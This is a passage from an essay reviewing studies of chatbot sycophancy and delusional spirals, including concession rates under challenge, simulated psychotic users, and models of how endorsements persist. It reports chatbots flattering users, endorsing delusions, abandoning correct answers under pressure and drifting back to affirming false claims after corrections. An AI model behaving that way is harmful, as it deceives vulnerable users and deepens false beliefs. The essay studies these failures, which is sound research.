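Tran also tried inviting the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the stubborn errors and on 62% of the right answers it had kept. Tran counts this as fixing nothing, which is fair for trivia. But someone whose chatbot has praised her formula for a week would benefit a good deal from a reply expressing uncertainty. Abstention is also mildly informative, since the model was about 1.5 times as likely to abstain when its answer was wrong.

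### When the user brings evidence

A user can also back up her objection with evidence. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (*Why LLMs Give In*, 2026) studied this with 500 medical questions, five open models and 1.2 million trials. For each question, they wrote a plausible false claim, which a physician checked. In single-turn trials, the user included the false claim in the first message. In multi-turn trials, the model answered first, and the user challenged it with the false claim only if the answer was correct. The user either offered no evidence or cited an invented journal article or invented clinical guidelines.

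Fake evidence made models give in more often in single-turn trials but less often in multi-turn trials. Compared with no evidence, the invented guidelines raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in single-turn trials and lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% in multi-turn trials, possibly because models spent more of their written reasoning evaluating the evidence when they had already given an answer. These rates are averages, though, and Qwen2.5-72B gave in more often to a challenge that cited a fake article (12.6%) than to one with no evidence (7.9%).

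When a user doubts a false theory and has real evidence, extra scrutiny could lead the model either to concede or to find an excuse. Ping and colleagues used only false evidence, so their results don't show which is more common.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the evidence is good by giving eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. In each, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the replies. The share of conversations with at least some sycophancy ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which a DeepSeek model had failed. The most common failure, found in a third of conversations on average, was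 giving in to insistence, distress or status when the user had offered no new reason.

One rule in *FIGS* requires a model to change its position when the user supplies facts that warrant it. At least 54 scenarios test this rule, and no model broke it in any of 16 full runs. This is the most direct support for pushback in any of these experiments, because the user is right and the model changes its position in response. However, the automated judge scores sycophancy by looking for content favoring what the user wants, so it may miss a model that rejects good evidence. The models had also given at most four earlier replies, whereas ChatGPT had been endorsing Brooks's theory for weeks.

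### What a concession is worth

If a chatbot withdraws any claim that a user challenges, whether the claim is true or false, the withdrawal is no evidence either way and should not change her confidence. She could get the claim back by challenging the withdrawal. If she later decides that the chatbot backed down only because she pushed, she will be right, and she can keep believing her theory without feeling that she has ignored evidence.

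More generally, a concession favors her doubt by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{concedes} \mid \text{her doubt is right})}{P(\text{concedes} \mid \text{her doubt is wrong})}$$

Experiments with mistaken users measure only the denominator of this fraction. But the numerator can't exceed 1, so the experiments also set an upper limit on what a concession could be worth.

| Challenge | Right answers that the model gave up | Most that a concession can be worth |
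|---|---|---|
| One medical challenge with fake guidelines (Ping and colleagues) | 5.7% | 17.6 |
| One medical challenge without evidence (Ping and colleagues) | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, within 5 replies (Tang and colleagues) | 25% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "I think that's wrong" (Tran) | 60% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, within 25 replies (Tang and colleagues) | 65% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, within 25 replies (Tang and colleagues) | 97% | 1.03 |

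The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but the table shows how much the type of challenge matters. A quick concession can be good evidence, but one that takes 25 rounds of argument is very weak evidence because the model would probably have conceded anyway.

If a concession divides the odds that a user's theory is true by 4, a user who was 70% sure should drop to 37%, which may well be enough to end the matter, but a user who was 99% sure should drop only to 96%. So even for an ideal reasoner, pushback that would correct her early on does little once she is nearly certain.

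Making models less sycophantic would raise these ratios, and developers have some control over sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to prioritize accuracy, GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the instruction also led to colder responses. In a separate set of scenarios about acknowledging the user's feelings and choices, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. A second prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this problem on all four models tested, but it reduced sycophancy less than the first.

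An uninformative concession can still do some good. Many users won't calculate a ratio. They will take the concession at face value, as the naive user in the vaccine model does. The concession also interrupts the praise for at least one reply.

### Some chatbots raise the doubt themselves

A user depends less on her own skepticism if the chatbot objects first. Researchers have tested whether chatbots do this by simulating users with delusional beliefs, and have found very large differences between models.

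*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface that ordinary people use. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted the messages back and forth for 20 turns and graded each reply. GPT-4o produced about three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning and GPT-5 increasingly toward the end, when the simulated user needed it more. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back.

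The same study gives a reason to distrust precise comparisons. Most researchers test models through the developer interface, but GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the ordinary interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better there. In the developer interface, GPT-5 also showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior in August 2025 and roughly the reverse in October, although the model's name stayed the same.

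Longer conversations can improve the responses of models that already handle delusions well. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* tested five models on messages from "Lee", a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Each model saw the messages with no history, after 50 turns of conversation and after 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more strongly with more history. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, when Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as literal truth and offered to write that he was overwhelmed and needed support. Gemini warned him that his family would see a "mental breakdown" and might try to intervene.

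The conversation history was full of endorsements by an earlier ChatGPT model, and the researchers presented them to each model as its own words. The safer models sometimes took responsibility for these mistakes before correcting them. So chatbots don't inevitably stick to their earlier statements, although one might conclude that they do from the older models that carried on Brooks's conversation.

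Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, found a similar difference between generations. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a user sliding into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 first described the situation in clinical terms on day 5, compared with day 24 for Claude Opus 4 and day 22 for GPT-4o. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem on days 7 and 14 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. The study ran only one conversation per model, and the user's messages didn't respond to the model's replies, so it couldn't show whether good advice would have helped.

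Chatbots seem to have a specific weakness with delusional content rather than a general failure to notice distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) paired each simulated delusional user with an equally distressed user who was not delusional. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. With the non-delusional users, the same scoring flagged fewer than 6% of any model's turns.

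Simulated users may be easier to recognize as unwell than real ones. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided this problem by replaying excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm and having new models write the next reply at each point. Delusional behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, appeared in 86% of the original replies and 16% of GPT-5.4's. But the researchers had picked the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, and it scored 50% when it wrote new replies to the same excerpts. The fall from 50% to 16% is still large, but newer models weren't uniformly safer, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored 70%.

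In *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, whereas GPT-5.2 had become more careful with Lee when given a long history. Lee's history escalates steadily to an obvious crisis, so the danger may be easier to recognize than in real users' messier conversations.

These experiments compare models, and none compares users who voice doubts with users who don't. They support the case for pushback indirectly, since a model that resists delusions unprompted is unlikely to oppose a user who begins to question one. The delusion tests also include no models from after the first half of 2026. *FIGS* tests later models, but for everyday sycophancy, and still finds plenty of it.

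### The people whose doubts worked

Reported cases leave out the conversations in which pushback worked best. Someone who tells a chatbot "this can't be right", gets a frank answer and closes the window has no reason to join a support group, sue a company or donate a chat log. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed came from people who had already appeared in news stories about chatbot delusions.

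Suppose 1,000 people begin to take a false theory seriously, and 400 of them voice a doubt in the first few days. Of those 400, 10% (40 people) go on to spiral, compared with 20% (120 people) of the 600 who voice none. A researcher who collected the logs of all 160 would see the 40 doubters who spiraled but not the 360 who were fine. The researcher could not tell from those logs that doubters had half the risk of the others.

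Even complete records wouldn't prove that the doubts helped. People who question a theory early may be less drawn to it, and might have dropped it even without voicing their doubts.

Reported cases also omit some people who still believe the theory. Users generally join a support group for people harmed by a chatbot only after realizing that something went wrong. If a user raised doubts and the chatbot's defense convinced her so thoroughly that she still believes the theory today, her log is missing too, and it would have supported the stronger claim. The people who left early probably outnumber those who never left, since most people who briefly entertain an odd idea drop it, but nobody has counted either group. A company with full records could count both by finding every conversation in which a user first doubts a theory shared with the chatbot and tracking what happens afterward.

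The donated logs also come mostly from GPT-4o, which did worse than later ChatGPT models in the tests with delusional users.

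## Whether a challenge changes the rest of the conversation

A chatbot that concedes a user's point can go back to praising her theory a few replies later. Experiments that count concessions mostly can't detect this. Tang and colleagues ended each conversation as soon as the model gave in, and the simulated users in *FIGS* sent only five messages each.

How long a concession lasts probably depends on why the chatbot endorsed the theory. If the cause was sycophancy, its replies should stay critical for as long as the user stays doubtful. If the cause was self-consistency, one skeptical message may not be enough to outweigh all the endorsements already in the conversation.

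### Four paths of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong both tendencies were, using the same donated logs from 19 users that Moore and colleagues had studied. A language model labeled each of the 390,447 messages by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

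One endorsement can make later ones more likely along four paths:

- Belief mirroring: the user's endorsement affects the chatbot's later replies.
- Self-consistency maintenance: the chatbot's endorsement affects its own later replies.
- Belief reinforcement: the chatbot's endorsement affects the user's later messages.
- Belief entrenchment: the user's endorsement affects her own later messages.

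For each path, Mehta and colleagues' statistical model keeps a running total $z$ of past endorsements, which fades over time:

$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the number of new endorsements since the last turn, and $\lambda$ sets how fast their influence decays. Time advances by one step for each message from whichever party is being influenced. The half-life, $\ln 2/\lambda$, is the number of such messages it takes for half of the influence to disappear. The probability $p_t$ that a chatbot's reply endorses a delusion then follows from

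$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user},t} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},t}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the right side multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline $\alpha$ averages −2.57, which corresponds to a 7% chance of endorsement when nobody has endorsed anything recently. A second equation of the same form covers the user's messages.

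| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life (turns) | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The coefficient of 5.68 greatly overstates the user's influence because the equation applies one step of decay before the chatbot's first reply. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, that step removes 78% of her influence. The next table shows how much a single endorsement from each side adds to the log-odds in each of the chatbot's next five replies, with the effect on the odds in brackets.

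| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one endorsement by the user | 1.25 (×3.5) | 0.28 (×1.3) | 0.06 (×1.1) | 0.01 (×1.0) | 0.00 (×1.0) |
| After one endorsement by the chatbot | 0.95 (×2.6) | 0.73 (×2.1) | 0.56 (×1.7) | 0.42 (×1.5) | 0.32 (×1.4) |

The user's endorsement affects the next reply only slightly more than the chatbot's own previous endorsement does, and it affects replies less from the second one onward. Summed over all later replies, the chatbot's endorsement adds 4.0 to the log-odds and the user's adds 1.6.

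Chatbots also endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as users did, which is another reason their influence on themselves is the largest on average. This self-influence multiplied the odds of endorsement by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of the chatbots' replies. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user has started it. They argue that public discussion has focused too much on sycophancy and too little on self-consistency.

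The paper also describes the chatbot's influence on users as longer-lasting than users' influence on the chatbot, but both have half-lives of less than one turn. A user's own last endorsement has more weight in her next message than the chatbot's (0.76 compared with 0.53).

### What the estimates imply for a user who stops agreeing

Suppose the user and the chatbot have both endorsed her theory in every message for so long that the running totals have leveled off. On the average estimates, the chatbot's next reply has a 96% chance of endorsing it too. If she sends a message that doesn't endorse it, the chance falls only to 86%.

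But suppose this reply doesn't endorse the theory either. The table shows the chance that the next reply endorses it again, and how that chance changes the longer the chatbot goes without endorsing it. In the middle column, the user also continues not to endorse the theory. In the last column, she has just endorsed it again.

| Replies in a row without an endorsement | User still holds off | User endorses the theory again |
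|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 74% |
| 3 | 32% | 62% |
| 5 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |

So if a user returns to her theory after a single concession, the chatbot will very likely return to it too. She would have to avoid the theory for several turns before the chance of the chatbot returning to it fell below 50%. In a new conversation the two figures would be 7% and 21%, but only because the statistical model sets every running total to zero when a conversation starts.

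These numbers are for an average participant after an unusually long and unbroken run of agreement. The equation also counts a doubt only as a missing endorsement, so "I don't believe tides can predict earthquakes" and "What should I cook tonight?" both enter it as zero. It counts the chatbot's replies the same way, so a blunt correction has the same value as a recipe. A correction might well have more effect than a change of subject, and a chatbot that tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies might stick to it. Mehta and colleagues modeled only endorsements, and they list the effect of refusals and corrections as a question for future work.

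### Whether the chatbot's own words are the cause

The estimates show which events tend to follow others. They rest on Granger causality, which tests whether one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. Mehta and colleagues found that removing the path from chatbot to user made their model fit the logs significantly worse (p < .001). But with 390,000 messages, even a weak association would be statistically significant, and something outside the model could be influencing both the user and the chatbot.

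The topic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the chatbot's apparent self-consistency. A user who believes she has discovered a law of nature might write "Turn that into an abstract", then "Make it shorter", then "Now write a cover letter". She doesn't endorse anything in these messages, but the chatbot answers each one as if the discovery were real. In the statistical model, the whole run would count as the chatbot's influence on itself, although a chatbot with no memory of its own opinions might have written much the same replies to please her.

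The labels may add to the problem. The labeling model saw the three messages before each one it judged, so an obvious delusion in one message could have influenced its labels for the next three. Most of the three human raters disagreed with the model on about a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged and a third of the user messages. Random errors in the user labels would tend to make users look less influential than they were, and some of their influence could be wrongly attributed to the chatbot's own earlier messages.

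The sample is also narrow. It consists of 19 people who had severe delusional episodes, mostly using GPT-4o where the model is known. Findings about older models often don't last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They counted 22 of the findings as expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. One of these was that models abandon correct answers when challenged. (Tang and colleagues still got 2026 models to give in by objecting up to 25 times, so perhaps mainly brief challenges have become less effective.) However, models' tendency to adjust their praise to what the user prefers had become stronger.

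So a model from late 2026 may have different half-lives from GPT-4o, and they could be longer or shorter. A model that abandons its correct answers less often might be giving more weight to evidence, in which case it should also drop a false theory more readily. Or it might abandon all of its answers less often, including the false ones.

The chatbot's own earlier words still seem likely to have some influence on its replies, given how readily Gemini and Claude continued from ChatGPT's endorsements of Brooks's theory. But the safer models in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* did break with earlier endorsements, so it seems training can weaken the tendency to stay consistent with them. That tendency may have been especially strong in the models behind the worst cases.

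Developers usually test whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should also test whether it can recover after endorsing one, because some endorsements will still occur across billions of messages a week. This reasoning holds even if the paper's estimates are off.

### Corrections that fade

Luthra (2026) came closer to such a test in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, published on the forum LessWrong in November. The experiments used simulated users adapted from code that Tim Hua wrote to test how chatbots respond to psychosis. The models were DeepSeek V4-Flash, a Qwen model and a small Claude model, which is identified in the post as both Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5.

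Luthra tried three ways of correcting a model partway through a conversation: telling it, on the fourth turn, to be honest; telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident; and having it assess its own conduct. All three produced explicit pushback against the delusional claims, but each time, once the simulated user returned to the original line, the models drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

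When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticized them correctly. This matches what happened with Brooks and Gemini, and it rules out the simplest explanation for the relapses, that the models couldn't identify the errors.

Luthra favors a self-consistency explanation, in which the model uses its own earlier validation as context and a brief correction can't outweigh all of it. Luthra says this is untested. Sycophancy explains the relapses just as well. The models went back to affirming the claims after the user did, which would also happen if a chatbot ignored its earlier replies and simply agreed with the latest message. A test that could separate the two explanations would have kept the simulated user neutral after the correction. If the model had still gone back to the delusion, sycophancy toward the latest message would have been an unlikely cause.

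The test outside the conversation has a similar weakness, because it removed both the model's earlier endorsements and the user who wanted to hear them.

Another of Luthra's results points toward sycophancy. In six of the scenarios, the simulated user was an AI agent instead of a person, and the model was more critical of both the claims and the agent making them. Self-consistency alone can't explain this, since a model has no earlier replies to be consistent with when a conversation starts. Sycophancy could easily produce the first endorsements, and self-consistency could then preserve them.

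Luthra also tested whether the user's seniority or the emotional content of the messages was responsible, and found no clear effect of either. But these tests used one model and few conversations, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Most of the other interventions were also run only on the Claude model. The relapses happened with all three kinds of correction, so they should be taken seriously, but it is hard to tell from these experiments how often a user should expect them.

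A model that starts out right can still waver. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which a simulated user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement from one exchange to the next. A user who gets the answer she hoped for from such a model has little basis for predicting its next reply.

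### Repeating the correction on every turn

Luthra's corrections came once, and then the conversation continued. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a constant reminder, though they mainly aimed to measure whether chatbots amplify delusional language.

Shimgekar and colleagues built simulated users from the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. A small model, GPT-5-nano, read five of a person's posts and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model. For comparison, they also simulated people with similar writing habits who posted about topics such as cooking and engineering.

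A classifier gave each message a DelusionScore from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the text was delusion-related. For simulated users from the first group, the score rose by an average of about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots. It fell slightly for the comparison group.

The rise was steepest in conversations about whether reality is real. The chatbots' remarks in these conversations were often mild, such as that it can be hard to prove what is real. The rise doesn't seem to have required flattery or firm endorsement. A chatbot that responds to "Is any of this real?" with an even-handed discussion may keep the topic going without defending any claim.

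Shimgekar and colleagues then gave the chatbot the DelusionScore of the user's latest message before each reply. The scores, which had been rising, now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The chatbots became more cautious, avoided encouraging the delusion and steered toward neutral clarification or support.

By contrast, Luthra's second correction gave the model similar information about the user's state of mind, but only once. Perhaps a correction has to be repeated to keep working. The comparison is loose, though, because the models, simulated users and measures were all different.

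The decline may also be misleading. The classifier learned from posts in different forums, so the score partly measures what a message is about. A chatbot can lower it by changing the subject, which may be helpful but doesn't show that anyone's conviction has weakened. The score was also both the signal given to the chatbots and the measure of success. However, the decline has some independent support from two human annotators, who judged whether delusional language was falling in each of 100 conversations. Their verdicts matched the presence or absence of the reminder 88% of the time.

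The larger problem is that a language model, GPT-5-nano, played the user. It will tend to follow a chatbot that steers toward calmer topics, whereas a person who has spent weeks on a theory might argue or take the theory to another chatbot. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are stress tests, and they make no clinical claims.

The reminder also came from outside the conversation. A user would have to restate her doubt in message after message to imitate it, and someone who did that would probably not be in a false-belief spiral. Brooks, by comparison, voiced doubts in about one exchange in a hundred.

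### Replaying real conversations with an inserted doubt

Mehta and colleagues suggest basing future tests on real delusional conversations, either by replaying them or by training simulated users on them. A replay could also show how long the effect of a user's doubt lasts, but existing replays of real users' chats stop after one new reply, and none inserts a doubt.

To test whether a challenge has a lasting effect, an experimenter would start from points in real logs where the chatbot had already endorsed a falsehood several times, continue with either doubting or neutral messages, and count how many later replies endorse the falsehood. Each continuation should run for at least 20 replies, because in Mehta and colleagues' logs a high level of chatbot self-influence was still detectable 17 replies later. After only five replies, the experimenter could mistake a temporary pause in the endorsements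 for a lasting change.

It is less clear what the user should write after the inserted doubt, since her real messages responded to replies that are no longer in the conversation. There are at least three options, and each tests something different. If she sends only neutral requests, any return to the falsehood comes from the chatbot, which isolates self-consistency. If she goes back to her theory, the test repeats Luthra's experiments with real conversation histories. A simulated user trained on the logs would be the most realistic, but the results would depend on how well it imitates people who doubt.

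In a further variation, the experimenter could test the cause by rewriting the chatbot's earlier replies so that they neither endorse nor reject the theory, while leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the user's doubt then has a more lasting effect, the earlier endorsements were causing the chatbot to keep supporting the theory. If the rewriting makes no difference, self-consistency matters less than Mehta and colleagues believe.

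Distinguishing an endorsement rate of 80% from one of 70% at a given reply takes about 300 continuations per version, which a computer can generate quickly. The number of people matters more than the number of continuations, because continuations of one person's conversation resemble each other, and 19 people is a small sample.

A replay would also avoid an ethical problem, because it varies the messages sent to the chatbot and no person reads the answers. Mehta and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically try to draw people into delusional episodes by varying what a chatbot tells them. Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Mehta and colleagues plan to release the label for each message but not the text, so the experiment is open mainly to teams that already hold such logs and to the companies that run the chatbots.

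If the chatbot soon endorsed the falsehood as often in the versions with a doubt as in the neutral ones, its concessions would be real but temporary, as the weaker claim implies. If it kept endorsing the falsehood less often for 20 replies, a single challenge would do more good than Luthra's results suggest. If the doubt eventually made it endorse the falsehood more often, that would be the first direct experimental evidence for the stronger claim on the chatbot's side of the conversation.

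## What arguing with a chatbot does to the user's own confidence

Replaying a conversation with a doubt inserted could show how the doubt changes the chatbot's replies, but not what the user would believe after reading them. She might accept an elaborate defense of her theory, or notice that it doesn't answer her question and trust the chatbot less. Psychologists have studied for decades how argument affects confidence, but usually by attacking people's beliefs rather than having them question their own.

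### Beliefs that survive an attack

In 2002, the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported that people who resist an attempt to persuade them can become more certain of the view they already held. In several experiments, participants faced an argument against one of their attitudes. Those who resisted it became more certain only if they believed the argument was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. The extra certainty affected how well the attitude withstood later attacks and how closely people's intentions matched it.

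In follow-up experiments, participants who argued against a message became more certain of their own views when the message came from an expert, but not when it came from someone with little expertise. The effect also appeared mainly in people who thought carefully about the message.

Becoming more confident in a theory because it survived an objection is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a user expects a strong objection to defeat 70% of false theories but only 5% of true ones. If her theory survives, the likelihood ratio in its favor is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. A weak objection defeats hardly any theories, true or false, so the ratio for surviving one is close to 1.

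The reasoning fails when a chatbot can produce a plausible answer to almost any objection. Suppose that, with the chatbot defending it, a theory survives an objection 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Each survived objection should then raise the odds that the theory is true by only about 6%. A user who starts at 50%, raises four strong objections and takes each answer at face value will end up 99% sure, although the answers justify only 55%. If she had raised no objections, she would have had no answers to count as evidence. The numbers are invented, but this is how the stronger claim could come true in a user's mind, with each doubt becoming a test that the theory seems to pass.

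In Tormala and Petty's experiments, however, participants defended their own views against someone else's attack. In a false-belief spiral, the user raises the objection and the chatbot answers it, so the effect may not carry over. "Do I sound delusional?" is not a strong objection, and a user who doubts her own expertise may not be impressed to see it answered. Reading the chatbot's answer also takes less thought than working one out. On the other hand, she may think her own worst worry is the strongest possible objection, and she may regard the chatbot as an expert defender.

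The conditions fit best when a user cites someone else's expert objection, as the user in the donated logs did with articles against AI sentience, and worst when a user only expresses vague self-doubt. The research therefore offers a plausible mechanism for the stronger claim for some kinds of pushback, but it doesn't directly support that claim, because no one in these experiments attacked their own belief and watched someone else defend it.

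### Judging evidence by what one already believes

The user's existing belief also affects how she interprets the chatbot's answer. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other suggested that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and reported holding its view more strongly afterwards. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

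A balanced reply from a chatbot could have the same effect. A user who is 90% sure of her theory should still be 90% sure after reading one point in its favor and an equally strong point against it. But if she lets the favorable point triple her odds and the unfavorable one divide them by only 1.5, she becomes about 95% sure.

People can also dismiss a plain correction. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), students repaired faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. One student was sure that a program wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere), but the chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on something the student still thought was wrong.

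Researchers disagree about how far this goes. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a "psychological immune system" protects people's self-image by strengthening the beliefs they care about most. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that most evidence contradicts this. During the 2016 US election, for instance, people who encountered opposing political information on Facebook became less polarized. In other experiments, small payments for correct answers made partisans' answers more moderate, which suggests that people sometimes state extreme views to support their side without fully believing them. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students had no money at stake, and they judged for themselves how far their views had moved.

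The most extreme version of the idea is the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the falsehood more. In a study Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010, conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired, so the effect now looks rare at best.

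This is encouraging if a user's doubt leads the chatbot to admit that her theory is wrong, since she will probably move at least some way toward the truth. It doesn't refute the stronger claim, though, which is about cases where the chatbot answers her doubt with an argument for the falsehood instead of a correction. People who are persuaded by good arguments may also be persuaded by bad ones that sound equally good. Biased assimilation mainly supports the weaker claim. It explains why an honest answer might not end a spiral, but it would equally affect how she treats evidence she came across without voicing any doubt.

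### Reassurance that has to be repeated

People with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask others for reassurance, for example that a mole is harmless or that they locked the door. In the standard clinical account, the answer brings relief for a while, then the doubt returns and the person asks again. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick described this pattern in 1986 in two patients who feared they were seriously ill. Because asking brings relief, the patient keeps doing it and never learns that the doubt would have faded without an answer.

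Repetition may increase the doubt. In a 2003 experiment by Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt, healthy volunteers repeatedly checked a virtual gas stove. Their memory of the last check stayed accurate, but they trusted it less. Clinicians often treat reassurance seeking as a form of checking, but checking a stove is not the same as asking another person.

Applying any of this to chatbots is conjecture. Brooks's 50 or more requests for a reality check look similar, as do Micky Small's repeated questions about whether her soulmate was real. A chatbot may also make the habit easier to sustain, because it answers within seconds at any hour, while a friend will eventually object to hearing the same question. But a patient who asks about a mole is afraid that the worry is true, whereas Brooks seems to have hoped that his theory was true. Someone who gets the answer she hopes for may have less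 reason to ask again.

Even if the parallel with patients who seek reassurance holds, it supports only the weaker claim, that a user who argues with a chatbot might end up worse off than if she had walked away. These patients don't become steadily more confident, because their confidence doesn't last. The same cycle could prolong a user's conversation and expose her to more endorsements of her theory. The parallel doesn't show that she would end up worse off than someone who continued the same conversation without voicing doubt, which is the stronger claim.

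Chandra and colleagues suggest a different psychological parallel, co-rumination, in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Co-rumination resembles the feedback loop between user and chatbot, but it has no obvious counterpart to a user who pushes back.

### Who notices the flattery

Users can't discount flattery they haven't noticed. Bo and colleagues had 24 undergraduates each work on two faulty programs, with a different chatbot for each. They instructed one chatbot to validate the students' mistaken ideas and let the other correct them. After 10 to 15 minutes, students had made an average of 49% of the possible improvement to the program with the correcting chatbot, compared with 5% with the flattering one.

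Even so, 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and the students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some who noticed a difference blamed their own questions. One thought the flattering chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions.

Before and after each session, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Mistaken beliefs improved significantly with the correcting chatbot, but not with the flattering one (p = .77). So flattery seems to have left misconceptions in place without measurably strengthening them. This fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one, although 24 students are too few to rule out a modest strengthening. In interviews, some students said that asking everyday chatbots "are you sure?" was futile, which also fits the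 weaker claim but is only an impression.

People are much better at noticing flattery when they are asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. The students' failure to notice may therefore have had more to do with attention than ability. The gap between the two kinds of chatbot in perceived uncritical agreement was smaller in personal conversations than in moral ones (1.5 points compared with 2.0), and many spirals involve personal matters.

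Praise seems to reduce a chatbot's perceived authenticity more than agreement does. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their view or kept giving both sides. Half of the chatbots also praised the participant. The table shows how authentic people found them on a seven-point scale.

| | Adopts the user's view | Gives both sides |
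|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic (interaction p = .033). Of the participants whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed skepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". Several people whose chatbot agreed without praising them thought their own arguments had persuaded it.

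This suggests that accusing a chatbot of flattery could backfire. If the chatbot drops the compliments but keeps agreeing, its agreement may seem more sincere than before. Sun and Wang didn't test this, since each participant encountered only one chatbot style. Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars also didn't change significantly overall, so the study shows an effect on trust but not on belief.

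### Noticing it and going along anyway

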